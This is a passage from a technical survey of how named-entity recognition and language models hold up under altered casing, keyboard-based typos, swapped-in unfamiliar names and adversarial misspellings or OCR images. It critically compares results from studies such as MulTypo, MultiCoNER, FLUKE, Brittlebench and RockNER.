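| Náplava and colleagues | Neural, later design | German | 82.65 | 73.61 | not tested |

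The two ELMo taggers score similarly on text with altered casing, so the well-known collapse was not a one-off result. The two English taggers without ELMo follow the same published design from 2016 and score almost the same on clean text, 90.8 and 90.63, but with altered casing they score 0.4 and 81.47. Some detail of how the teams built or trained them must greatly affect how well they handle casing changes.

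Náplava and colleagues found that lowercasing cost German only 9 points, while English and Czech each lost more than 30 and ended up at around 50. They attribute the difference to most capitalised words being names in English and Czech but not in German. This explanation fits their own results but not the German tagger whose score fell from 79.5 to 6.5. That tagger may have learned to ignore lowercase words, the second rule from the start of this section. If so, it would find almost nothing in lowercase German, however little it gains from capitals otherwise. Whether a tagger relies on that rule seems to depend on its design as well as on the language, so a good German result for one system doesn't remove the need to test another.

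Taggers scored higher on uppercase text than on lowercase text in all the English rows with both scores. The order reversed when Bodapati and colleagues trained and tested on OntoNotes instead. The ELMo tagger scored 88.7 on ordinary text, 66.6 in lowercase and 48.9 in uppercase. The uppercase headings and sports tables in CoNLL-2003 probably explain the difference, since a tagger trained on them learns what names look like in capitals. A good result on one test doesn't predict a good result on the other, so a tester needs to run both.

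Mixed training recovered most of the lost performance on lowercase text in every language, but it lowered scores on ordinary text more in other languages than in English. Without ELMo, the German tagger's score rose from 6.5 to 69.7 on lowercase text and fell by 2.7 points on ordinary text, while the English tagger's fell by 0.4.

### Newer models

There is little evidence on how casing affects current NER systems. The largest recent casing study, by Dillitzer and colleagues, tests 13 language and vision-language models on answering questions and locating objects in images, but doesn't test named-entity recognition. The researchers changed the case of the correct answer in the prompt, of the text around it, or of both. The largest average loss was 13.96 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, when the correct answer was in alternating case ("tArGeT") and everything else was in lowercase.

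That figure is also an average of very different results. The model lost 30.77 points on one multiple-choice exam, 8.48 on another and 2.64 on a reading test. Putting the whole prompt in lowercase, which severely degraded the 2019 taggers' performance, changed each of the three scores by less than one point.

Dillitzer and colleagues think that alternating case makes words harder for a model to interpret. But only the correct option looked strange, so a model might simply have chosen the normal-looking ones. This second explanation fits the small loss on the reading test, which has no list of options. It also fits the result that putting the correct answer in capitals raised the score on one exam from 29.59% to 44.39%, as expected if the capitals revealed the answer. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence of how models handle a user's message typed entirely in odd casing.

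Two text-only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, scored under 10% on all three benchmarks even with normal casing, and one of them got 0.33% on an exam. The study also reports that changing the casing barely affected these models, but their scores had little room to fall, so this is no evidence of robustness.

Uppercase text can still reduce a language model's accuracy because most models split text into tokens, short chunks learned from training text, and "DUARTE" may split into quite different tokens from "Duarte". *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) compares a token-based model with one that builds words from individual bytes. On multiple-choice questions in capitals, the token-based model lost three times as much accuracy as the byte-based one.

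For NER itself, the closest recent test is by Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*. They built compact models that find identifying details in Dutch medical notes, then altered 300 notes, one feature at a time, such as the capitalisation of names or the format of dates. The model trained on synthetic notes lost the most recall, 4.6 points, when they changed the capitalisation of caregivers' names in notes from general practice. Its average loss over all the changes was 1.25 points. These losses are much smaller than those of 2019, but the test was also milder because it changed capitals only in the names, and the losses are reported only for recall.

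Some older tools still in use fail completely. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) describes a trial of the name finder in the long-established language library NLTK on all-uppercase US aviation records. The tool labelled every entity it found as an organisation. When the same records were in lowercase, it found no entities.

One way to avoid the problem is to use an uncased model, which lowercases all its input and so passes every consistency test on casing by design. Mathews compared cased and uncased versions of BERT on ordinary text to measure the effect of removing capitals. Both reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.94 on CoNLL-2003. On OntoNotes, which neither had been trained on, the cased version scored 0.77 and the uncased one 0.73. Capitals thus helped more on unfamiliar text, at least where they were reliable.

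A system's score on noisy text is a poor measure of how casing affects it. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) compared nine systems on CoNLL-2003, which is news text, and WNUT-17, a set of noisy posts by internet users. The language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0.753 on the news and 0.506 on the posts, while GLiNER-large, a specialised NER model, scored 0.739 and 0.599. Missing capitals may explain some of the drop, but the posts differ from news in many other ways. For example, 98% of the names in the WNUT-17 test set never occur in its training data, against 46% for CoNLL-2003. Isolating the effect of casing would require running the same nine systems on the CoNLL-2003 sentences in lowercase.

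## Typos and small edits across languages

The typos people make depend partly on their keyboard layout. On an English keyboard, R is next to T and far from P, so a typist is much more likely to mistype "Duarte" as "Duatte" than as "Duapte". Russian and Greek layouts put different letters next to each other, so their users make different typos. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, introduced MulTypo, a program that generates typos for 12 languages from their keyboard layouts, and used it to test 18 language models.

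### Two typos in an invoice line

The user sets a typo rate, and MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words. "Paid to Ines Duarte, 1,850 EUR" has six words, so a rate of 40% gives 2.4, which rounds to two typos. The program then goes through these steps for each typo:

1. Choose a word. Longer words attract more typos, so a word's chance is proportional to the square root of its length. The program skips one-letter words and anything containing a number, which rules out "1,850". Leaving the comma aside, the square roots for the other five words are 2 (Paid), 1.41 (to), 2 (Ines), 2.45 (Duarte) and 1.73 (EUR). They add up to 9.60, so "Duarte" has a chance of 2.45/9.60, or 26%.
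2. Choose a letter. People rarely mistype the start of a word, so the first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with even steps in between. In "Duarte", the r has a weight of 0.15 out of a total of 0.75, or a 20% chance.
3. Choose an operation. Replacing, deleting and swapping each have a chance of 28.25%, and inserting has 15.25%. A replacement uses the key directly to the left or right, so r becomes e or t. An insertion adds a neighbouring letter after the correct one. A swap needs two adjacent letters that different hands type, because swaps often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. The u and a in "Duarte" can change places, but the a and r can't, since the left hand types both.
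4. Halve the word's weight, so that the next typo is more likely to land elsewhere.

Suppose the program replaces the r in "Duarte" with a t, then swaps the a and the i in "Paid". The line becomes "Piad to Ines Duatte, 1,850 EUR".

Both names still begin with a capital. The first letter has a weight of zero, so the capital will nearly always remain, and it is one of the best clues for an NER program. MulTypo does not test misreadings such as "lnes" for "Ines".

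### Whether the typos look real

Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences with typos as natural or unnatural. MulTypo generated the typos in half of the sentences. The other half had random typos, made with the same four operations but without MulTypo's keyboard rules. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.79 of those with random typos. MulTypo scored significantly higher in 11 of the 12 languages. In Arabic, MulTypo scored 6.00 and random typos scored 6.60, so MulTypo's keyboard rules may not capture how people mistype Arabic.

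The evidence is weaker for some languages. Nine of the 15 judges for Georgian, and eight of the 15 for both Armenian and Bengali, had only a basic knowledge of the language. MulTypo models typing on physical keyboards, not on phones, where typing errors and automatic correction work differently. It doesn't cover Chinese, because people usually type a phonetic spelling and then pick the character from a list.

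### Results for 18 models

The 18 models are nine base models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families and an instruction-tuned version of each. They have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tasks did not include NER; they were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, exam questions, maths word problems and translation.

Scores fell on every task as the typo rate rose, but by very different amounts. At a 10% typo rate, the Qwen models' average barely changed on sentence inference and fell from just over 50 to about 45 on reading comprehension. In maths, it fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at a 70% typo rate.

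For one model, Gemma-3-4B, the researchers compared MulTypo with random typos in English, German, French and Hindi:

| Task | MulTypo, 10% | MulTypo, 40% | MulTypo, 70% | Random, 10% | Random, 40% | Random, 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence inference | 55.83 | 49.30 | 43.20 | 56.25 | 48.83 | 40.67 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.58 | 64.90 | 61.85 | 74.83 | 63.20 | 56.20 |
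| Exam questions | 43.43 | 37.52 | 31.27 | 35.73 | 33.20 | 30.62 |
| Maths problems | 53.80 | 42.70 | 38.80 | 46.90 | 26.00 | 12.00 |
| Translation | 35.35 | 31.39 | 29.68 | 35.47 | 30.16 | 24.21 |

The exam questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. At a typo rate of 70%, the model scored not far above that with either kind of typo, so the two scores could not differ much.

Larger models lost less in the Gemma family, where the relative loss at a rate of 10% was 9.9% for the small model, 5.7% for the medium one and 3.7% for the large one. In the Qwen family the losses were 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%, so size made no consistent difference. Training models to follow instructions and adding worked examples to the prompt both raised scores on clean text, but neither made models more robust.

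Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in English and other Latin-script languages with plenty of training data. The Gemma results fit this fairly well. At a rate of 10%, these models lost 11.9% of their score in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 9.7% in Arabic, but only 2.8% in French and 1.5% in German, and they gained 2.0% in English. The Qwen models lost 5.6% in English, more than in French, German, Russian or Arabic.

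The language averages also cover different tasks, so they are not fully comparable. Typos did the least harm on sentence inference, which was not tested in Bengali, and some of the most on maths, which was not tested in Greek. Part of the gap between Bengali (a 10.6% loss for Gemma) and Greek (a 0.2% gain) may therefore come from the choice of tasks.

### Realistic typos do less damage

Random typos hurt Gemma-3-4B more than MulTypo's did in most comparisons, with by far the largest gap in maths. A second test on Qwen3-4B gave a similar result. The difference was statistically significant at all three typo rates in maths and reading comprehension, but at none in sentence inference or exam questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models' training text already contains realistic typos. Testing with only random typos would then overestimate the damage that ordinary typing does.

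However, MulTypo may instead understate the harm from real errors. The researchers also tested Gemma-3-4B with errors collected from Wikipedia's edit history, and these were usually more harmful than MulTypo's. In maths at a rate of 70%, the model scored 16.40 with the Wikipedia errors and 38.80 with MulTypo's. Across the five tasks and three rates, MulTypo's typos were the mildest of the three kinds in 12 of 15 comparisons. Some of the Wikipedia errors replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the comparison gives no reason to treat the harm measured with MulTypo as an upper limit on the harm from real errors.

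### What protecting the numbers hides

MulTypo never alters numbers, whether written as digits or as words such as "three" and "million". Zhao and colleagues excluded them because changing a number can change the correct answer to a maths problem, and they wanted to measure the effect of typos alone. This makes the maths results more striking, because the models lost accuracy even though every number in the problems stayed intact.

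The suite's typos never change digits, so it cannot reveal a misread amount. In the invoice line, "1,850" stays the same at any typo rate, and a system that garbled every altered figure would lose no points. The same is true of phone and account numbers, which matter in personal-data detection. Testing these numbers requires separate cases in which the tester changes a digit and expects the changed number in the output.

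The protection also complicates the comparison with random typos. The paper describes the random version only as ignoring the keyboard layout. If that version also changed numbers, some of the drop in maths from 46.90 to 12.00 would come from problems whose correct answer had changed.

### Misspelt names in MultiCoNER 2

For NER, the main multilingual evidence on typos dates from 2023. *MultiCoNER v2* (Fetahu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of Wikipedia sentences in 12 languages with 33 entity types, such as politician, disease and private company. *SemEval-2023 Task 2* (Fetahu, Kar and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition that used this dataset and drew 47 teams. The organisers had lowercased the text and removed the punctuation, so systems had to find names without capitals even in sentences without typos.

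The organisers added errors to 30% of the test sentences in English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish and Chinese. Each of these sentences got between one and four errors. In the six languages with alphabets, the edits were:

| Edit to a letter | Share of edits |
| --- | --- |
| Replace it with a neighbour on the keyboard | 20% |
| Replace it with a letter that looks similar | 20% |
| Leave it out | 20% |
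| Repeat it | 20% |
| Add a keyboard neighbour next to it | 10% |
| Swap it with the next letter | 10% |

The Chinese test replaces characters with others that look or sound similar, using a list built with OCR and speech-recognition tools. The lookalikes make it partly a test of OCR errors, although, like LangTest, it uses no page images.

Errors fell on names with a probability of 80% in the alphabetic languages and 85% in Chinese. This makes the test much harsher than LangTest's, whose random typos mostly miss the names.

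To compare the two places an error can fall, Fetahu and colleagues damaged all the test sentences, once only in the names and once only in the words around them. They ran XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model trained for the task on clean text. These are its macro-averaged F1 scores:

| Language | Errors around names | Errors inside names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.42 |
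| French | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Italian | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Portuguese | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Swedish | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Ukrainian | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The average F1 score is 0.52 with errors around names and 0.44 with errors inside them. The paper reports this gap as about 9%, which is a difference in F1 points; relative to the higher score, it is about 16%. The ordinary Ukrainian test set had no added errors, so it allows a comparison with clean text. The model scored 0.57 on that set, 3 points higher than with errors around names and 16 points higher than with errors inside them.

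On average, systems in the competition did about 10% worse on the noisy sentences. They were best at handling misspelt names of people and worst at handling misspelt names of groups, such as companies and bands. One of the strongest teams looked names up in a database by matching strings. This helped on clean sentences but not on noisy ones, presumably because a misspelt name no longer matches its entry.

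The overall ranking combined clean and noisy sentences. A system that loses ten F1 points on 30% of the sentences drops only about three points overall, which is easy to miss in a table where the best English system scored 85.53 and the baseline 52.98.

### Checking edits by hand

*FLUKE*, the suite that found rewordings more harmful than surface edits, has newer NER results, but only for English. GPT-4o made 17 kinds of edit to existing test sentences, from misspellings to passive voice and Singaporean English, and people then checked the edited sentences in two stages.

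In the first stage, up to four people saw each pair of sentences and decided whether the edit was the intended one and the new sentence still read well. They accepted 93% of the changes to casual style but only 50% of the changes that replaced a simple word with a derived one. A tester who used GPT-4o's edits without this check would be measuring something else in half of those cases. (The published acceptance rates leave out spelling and capitals.)

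In the second stage, people did the task themselves on the edited sentences, without seeing the original answers, to show whether the correct answer had changed. When an edit swapped two entities in an NER sentence, the correct labels changed in 94% of cases, and when it added a word with "and" or "or", they changed every time. A test that kept the old labels would mark those correct answers as wrong. The new labels are not certain either, since a majority of the annotators agreed on them for only 59% to 67% of the NER sentences in the groups with changed labels.

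The researchers then scored each model on the original and the edited sentence and averaged the size of the difference, ignoring its direction:

U = average of |score on edited sentence − score on original sentence| × 100

If F1 falls from 1.0 to 0.6 on one sentence and rises from 0.6 to 1.0 on another, the mean F1 is unchanged and U is 40. In NER, the average U over eight models was 5.0 for misspellings, 7.8 for punctuation and 11.5 for capitals. The larger effect of capitals is consistent with the casing experiments. The highest figure, 25.8, was for names and cultural terms from regions that are rare in training data. In most of these cases the models found the new names more easily than the old ones, so a high U doesn't necessarily mean that an edit made the results worse.

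The two reasoning models had the highest average U in NER, 13.0 for DeepSeek R1 and 9.3 for GPT-5, and the researchers conclude that these models are less robust than ordinary language models. The scores may instead reflect temperature settings, since both models ran at a temperature of 1 while the other language models ran at 0. At temperature 1, a model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same unedited sentence. DeepSeek R1's U was at least 8.2 for every kind of edit, which is consistent with much of it being random variation. Running the original sentences twice would show how much of U comes from this variation.

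### Same meaning or same answer

Human checks are expensive (those for *FLUKE* cost 7,233 euros), so some testers use a language model instead. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes a free IBM library with 68 edits in 11 families, meant to let different studies apply exactly the same typos. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and edited texts to check that the edits preserve meaning.

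Edits to layout, such as extra spaces, scored 1.00, which means the judge found the meaning unchanged every time. Edits to words scored 0.74. These include typos, synonyms, missing function words and confusions such as "their" for "there", so the score doesn't measure how often a plain typo changes the meaning. The score is also imprecise, because all the pairs came from only six source texts.

Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, since a judge will naturally find the same meaning in two nearly identical texts. As a control, Tran gave the judge edits that were meant to change the content, and it accepted 15% of them. In one published example, it wrongly accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

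*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark from Meta, reports a much higher figure. GPT-5, the judge, approved 99.8% of 2,400 edited questions, although these had the four kinds of edit most likely to cause trouble: typos, missing function words, merged words and split words. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time.

The two figures measure different things because Tran's judge compared the meaning of two texts, while Romanou and colleagues asked whether a person could still answer the question and would give the same answer. Deleting "of" from "Which of these is a metal" slightly damages the sentence but doesn't change the answer. The five failures were edits to a critical word or symbol, such as splitting "greater than" or deleting an "of" between two quantities. Like MulTypo, the benchmark keeps typos out of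 mathematical expressions, which helps explain the high rate.

In NER, the equivalent test is whether a person would still mark the same words with the same label, and the second stage of *FLUKE* checks this. "Ines Duatte" passes because it is still a person's name. The edit may still matter for a program that pays invoices, since the payee's name no longer matches the one on file.

### Fifty changed answers

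The change in average accuracy shows only the net effect of changed answers. Tran applied several edits to ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice school science questions, changing only the question and not the options. One edit swapped words that people often confuse, such as "of" and "off". It lowered accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average, but around fifty answers changed on each model.

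A drop of 0.85 points is a net loss of ten questions. If all fifty changes were answer flips, the model lost 30 correct answers and gained 20. About 4% of the answers depended on the edit. In one of the losses, the question became "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" and the model changed its answer from wind to snow.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the flips, because Tran took the option to which the model gave the highest probability instead of letting it write an answer. Many of the flips probably occurred where two options were almost tied. The gains are as suspect as the losses, because a model that gets a question right only when the question contains a mistake didn't reliably know the answer.

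The other edits had these average effects on the same questions:

| Edit | Example | Change in accuracy, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic typos | "Whaft best describeSS skin?" | −2.30 |
| Repeated letters | "Which isss aaaa renewable resource?" | −1.88 |
| Confused words | "Which off the following" | −0.85 |
| Extra spaces | two spaces between some words | −0.34 |

Tran published three flips for each edit, chosen because they were plausible mistakes. The examples therefore show that such flips happen, but not which edit causes most of them. None of the edits involves searching for the misspelling that would most harm a particular model.

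### Changed rankings

Romanou and colleagues applied their edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models. The October 2026 version of the paper reports losses of up to about 21%. The largest was for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, whose accuracy fell from 43.48% to 21.87% when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. Tran cites a maximum loss of 12%, from an earlier version. Typos did less damage, even though by default each word has a 50% chance of getting one. They lowered accuracy by 4.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 points for GPT-5 and between 7.1 and 9.3 points for the open-weight models.

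On code-writing tasks, edits to words had a far larger effect. Qwen-32B's success rate fell from 37.20% to 0.92%, largely because it copied the edits into its programs, which would be correct in transcription but is an error here. When a prompt split "number" in two, for example, the model wrote "numbe r" in the code, which then failed to run.

The paper also divides the variation in a model's results into two parts. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly, however they are worded, and always fails on the rest. All the variation is then between questions. Another model gets every question right in half of its versions. It has the same average accuracy of 50%, but all the variation comes from the wording. Romanou and colleagues calculate the share due to wording as

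share = variance within questions / total variance

and find that it is about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so this share also includes any random variation between runs and is an upper limit.

Edits lower some models' scores more than others', so they can change the ranking. For the six open-weight models, a single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases. That figure counts every change equally, whether two nearly equal models trade places or the best falls to last. Rank correlation better shows how much the ranking changed. With six models, it falls from 1 to 0.94 when two neighbours trade places. For typos it averaged 0.82, about the value if first and second, third and fourth, and fifth and sixth all traded places. For quotation marks around the prompt it was 0.67.

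Those rankings are for individual benchmarks. When the prompt contained only the question, neither typos nor the other edits to words changed the models' order by average score across all six. When the prompt also contained worked examples, typos lowered Qwen-32B's score from 77.88% to 59.62% and moved it from first place to fourth, behind two smaller Qwen models.

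## Replaced names and deliberately chosen misspellings

A tagger can find the payee in "Paid to Ines Duarte" by using the trigger words "Paid to" or by recognizing the name from its training data. An ordinary test score doesn't distinguish the two, because training and test data usually share many names. Researchers have therefore made tests harder, first by using names absent from the training data and later by searching for the misspellings that most reduce accuracy.

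### Names shared between training and test data

Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, measured how much this overlap raises scores. They trained three kinds of tagger on five English datasets and calculated a second F1 for each. In this second score, recall counts only the names that never occur in the training data, while precision still comes from the whole test set. These are the results for one of the taggers, ITER:

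| Dataset | Test items that share a name with the training data | F1, all names | F1, new names | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciERC | 50% | 69.2 | 67.4 | 1.9 |
| ACE05 | 70% | 89.5 | 82.7 | 6.8 |
| GENIA | 74% | 80.8 | 77.2 | 3.7 |
| CoNLL04 | 83% | 91.2 | 89.2 | 2.0 |
| NYT | 99% | 94.5 | 82.1 | 12.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a gap of 2 to 10 points, but in its full results for the three taggers, the gap ranges from 1.6 to 14.9. The gap depends on more than the amount of overlap, since it is smaller for CoNLL04 than for ACE05.

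The researchers also trained 825 models on data with different amounts of overlap. Models with more overlap tended to score clearly higher on the repeated names (a correlation of 0.52), but overlap correlated only weakly with scores on new names (0.18).

Most dataset builders divide their documents at random, so the same names appear in both the training and test sets. Babl and colleagues instead treat the dataset as a network in which each link between two documents is weighted by the number of names they share. A minimum-cut algorithm then divides the documents into sets of the required sizes while keeping the total weight of the cut links as low as possible. Suppose documents A and B share five names, C and D share four, and B and C share one. Putting A and B in one set and C and D in the other cuts a total weight of one, whereas putting A with C and B with D cuts ten.

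This method removed all overlap from four of seven datasets and reduced it in the other three. However, documents that share names often share a subject too, so the new test sets probably contain less familiar subjects as well as new names. Scoring the new names separately in the old test set, as in the table, avoids this problem.

The ordinary F1 can still be useful when the same names recur. A company that pays the same fifty suppliers every month benefits from a tagger that has learned their names. The score on new names matters more to a hospital, where new patients arrive every day.

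### A few words cause most of the errors

Words that appear in the training data can also be hard to label. *HardEval* (2020), by Bernier-Colborne and Langlais, distinguishes two kinds of hard word, those that never occur in the training data and those whose correct label differs from their usual label there. For example, "and" is rarely part of a name, but it is in "Monopolies and Mergers Commission". "Santa" occurs three times in the CoNLL-2003 training data, twice in a place name and once in a person's name. In the test data, it mostly occurs in "Santa Fe", short for a gold-mining company.

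These hard words make up 14.5% of the words in the CoNLL-2003 test set but account for 74% of the errors made by BERT and 85% to 88% of those made by three other systems. In OntoNotes, they make up 7% of the words and 63% to 73% of the errors.

Words whose label changed between the training and test data were harder than new words. On CoNLL-2003, BERT mislabelled 6% of the new words and 27% of those with a changed label. Some of these errors may come from inconsistent annotation. The annotators marked "EASTERN" as part of a name in the heading "EASTERN DIVISION" throughout the training data, but not in "EASTERN CONFERENCE" in the test data.

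### New names in the same sentences

A new name may also happen to be in a harder sentence, so comparing new names with familiar ones doesn't isolate the effect of the name. Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, kept the sentences and changed only the names. They collected 20 typical names for each of the world's 15 most populous countries. Then they replaced every person in the CoNLL-2003 test set with one of these names, scored the taggers, and repeated this for the next name. These are BERT's average scores for people's names, counted word by word:

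| Names in the test set | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| Common US names | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Indian | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Ethiopian | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| Less common or ambiguous US names | 88.5 | 92.3 |
| Indonesian | 85.8 | 92.0 |
| Vietnamese | 84.2 | 89.8 |

Common US names raised the score, so replacing names does not in itself lower it. Precision stayed at about 98% throughout. BERT's score fell almost entirely because it missed names, the same kind of error that prompted the customer complaint that led to LangTest.

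Scores differ widely between names from the same country. An older tagger that looks only at whole words averaged an F1 of 84.2 on Vietnamese names but scored 37.9 on "My On". It scored 37.8 on the American name "Trinity Washington". Both names consist of words that usually mean something else, so ambiguity probably explains part of the apparent effect of national origin.

The researchers also replaced places and organisations. BERT's F1 across all entity types fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. The older tagger's F1 fell from 91.2 to 80.7 and 73.6 respectively. It often made mistakes despite an obvious clue. For example, it correctly marked the football club in "Bottom team Reggiana" as an organisation, but marked "Ha Long Bay" as a person when that name replaced the club's.

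### Names chosen because taggers miss them

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, made the replacements harder still. Their program looks up each name in Wikidata, a public database, finds its precise class and picks another member of that class. Beijing might become Bari, since both count as big cities. For people, the program combines first, middle and last names at random. A language model then replaces some of the surrounding words with less expected ones. The table gives F1 scores for three taggers on the OntoNotes test set:

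| Tagger | Original | New names | New context | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that taggers tend to memorise names instead of working them out from the context. According to a footnote, however, they first gave the taggers each candidate name as a sentence of its own and kept only the names that the taggers got wrong. The 29-point drop for RoBERTa-CRF therefore does not estimate the effect of ordinary new names. The Vietnamese names, which nobody had selected for difficulty, lowered BERT's score by about 8 points, although that test was easier because it covered only people and scored single words.

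RockNER is more useful as a test of how well a tagger uses context when the name doesn't help identify the entity. Even by that standard, the results are poor. The best of three remedies was training on names with randomly replaced letters, and it raised RoBERTa-CRF's score on the new names only from 63.4 to 66.3.

### Language models and familiar names

A name that is absent from the NER training data may still be familiar to a large language model, because the model was pretrained on so much text. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open models, which averaged an F1 of 93.6 on CoNLL-2003 with the best output format. To test whether the models merely rely on memorised pairs of names and labels, they replaced labels such as "location" with arbitrary symbols, which they explained in the prompt, and concluded that the models do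 not. The test rules out simple recall of the label, but a model that has learned that Idaho is a state can still give it the symbol for places without using the sentence.

Newer models also have trouble with new names in a less familiar language. *Padārtha* (Sarkar, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tests models on verses from the *Mahābhārata*, a Sanskrit epic. Half of the name mentions in the test do not occur in the training data. Fine-tuned models, including versions of Qwen and Gemma, found far fewer of the new names than of the familiar ones. When a name had several possible types, the models tended to choose the most common one, as with the errors on "Santa". The researchers deliberately chose verses with rare names, so a typical passage would be easier.

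### The average edit and the worst edit

Misspellings raise a different problem, because a single name has many of them. Suppose a tester allows four misspellings of each of three city names and tries them all on an imaginary tagger:

| Name | Allowed misspellings | Recognised | Recognised every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lisbon | Libson, Lisbn, Lisboon, Lisbpn | 4 of 4 | yes |
| Madrid | Mardid, Madrd, Maddrid, Madrud | 3 of 4 | no |
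| Berlin | Belrin, Berln, Berllin, Berlun | 3 of 4 | no |

The tagger recognises 10 of the 12 misspellings, so its average accuracy is 83%. But it recognises every misspelling of only one of the three names, so its worst-case accuracy is 33%. The average doesn't determine the worst case, because if both failures had been misspellings of Berlin, the worst case would be 67% and the average would still be 83%.

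In general, a text counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the system is right on every allowed version of it:

worst-case accuracy = average over texts of the minimum over allowed edits of (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

Testing every misspelled version soon becomes impossible for whole sentences. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allows one edit inside each word, which gives even "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 versions. Testers usually have a program search for a version that causes an error instead, and they count the system as wrong on that text if the program finds one. The search can miss such versions, so the accuracy it measures is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

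### One letter in a film review

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed one changed letter per review, never the first or last letter of a word, and tried the possible changes until the classification changed. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8% with one changed letter and to 24.6% with two. Accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the changes are chosen to cause errors. The changes rarely affected human readers, who assigned the original sentiment to 48 of 50 altered reviews that the model had misclassified, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

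Retraining BERT on random misspellings, the kind of remedy that LangTest automates, didn't help, leaving accuracy at 41.0%. A separate program that predicts the intended words and passes them to BERT worked better, raising accuracy to 75.0% when one letter was changed. The best version replaces any word it can't identify with "a". Another version identified more words correctly but protected BERT slightly less (73.0%), because it turned the misspellings into a greater variety of words, which gave the search for harmful misspellings more distinct inputs to try against BERT.

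This defence would suit NER badly because it might replace unfamiliar surnames with "a". When Pruthi and colleagues used it in a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89% to 84% because the program changed some correctly spelled names.

### A guarantee and its price

Jones and colleagues found a way to calculate worst-case accuracy exactly. They put similar words into groups and give the model only a code for each group. For example, "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". If those words have separate codes, a typo can turn one code into the other. Giving them the same code prevents this, but the model can then no longer distinguish the two words. The method tries to give common words such as "at" and "about" separate codes and to merge words where a shared misspelling could otherwise change the code. A sentence then has so few possible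 codes that a computer can check them all.

The table compares average accuracy on six tasks, such as judging reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The typo corrector is the program from the film-review experiment.

| System | Unaltered text | After a search | Exact worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | not calculated |
| BERT retrained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | not calculated |
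| BERT with the typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | not calculated |
| BERT with word groups | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The search missed some failures even for the last system, whose score is 2.1 points higher after the search than in the exact calculation. For the other three systems, the true worst-case scores could be much lower than the table shows.

The guarantee lowers the score on unaltered text by 10.1 points, and the drop would probably be larger for NER. A name that resembles none of the 100,000 listed words becomes a blank. "Maria" and "Marta" differ by one inner letter, so they could get the same code, which would be useless to a program that has to pay the right person.

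BERT is far smaller than current language models, and these older experiments don't directly measure how often a deliberately chosen misspelling would mislead a newer model.

### Altered images of text

Someone can also fool OCR by changing the image and leaving the words as they are. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made small changes to pixels so that a person would read one word and Tesseract would output its opposite. They tried 120 pairs, such as "hire" and "fire", in 16 fonts and succeeded with over 90% of the words in most fonts. In an email, they made Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21", "5 minutes" as "50 minutes" and "Terry" as "Jerry".

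Errors like these carry over to programs that process the OCR output. On 250 altered film reviews, a sentiment classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to 5%. The researchers had picked only reviews that the classifier got right and for which they already knew word changes that would mislead it. The drop therefore shows that Tesseract passed on the chosen errors, but it doesn't measure how easily a typical review could be altered to mislead the classifier.

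The method required full access to Tesseract's internal workings, and the altered images did not fool other OCR programs. Changes large enough to survive printing and scanning usually made Tesseract reject the image.

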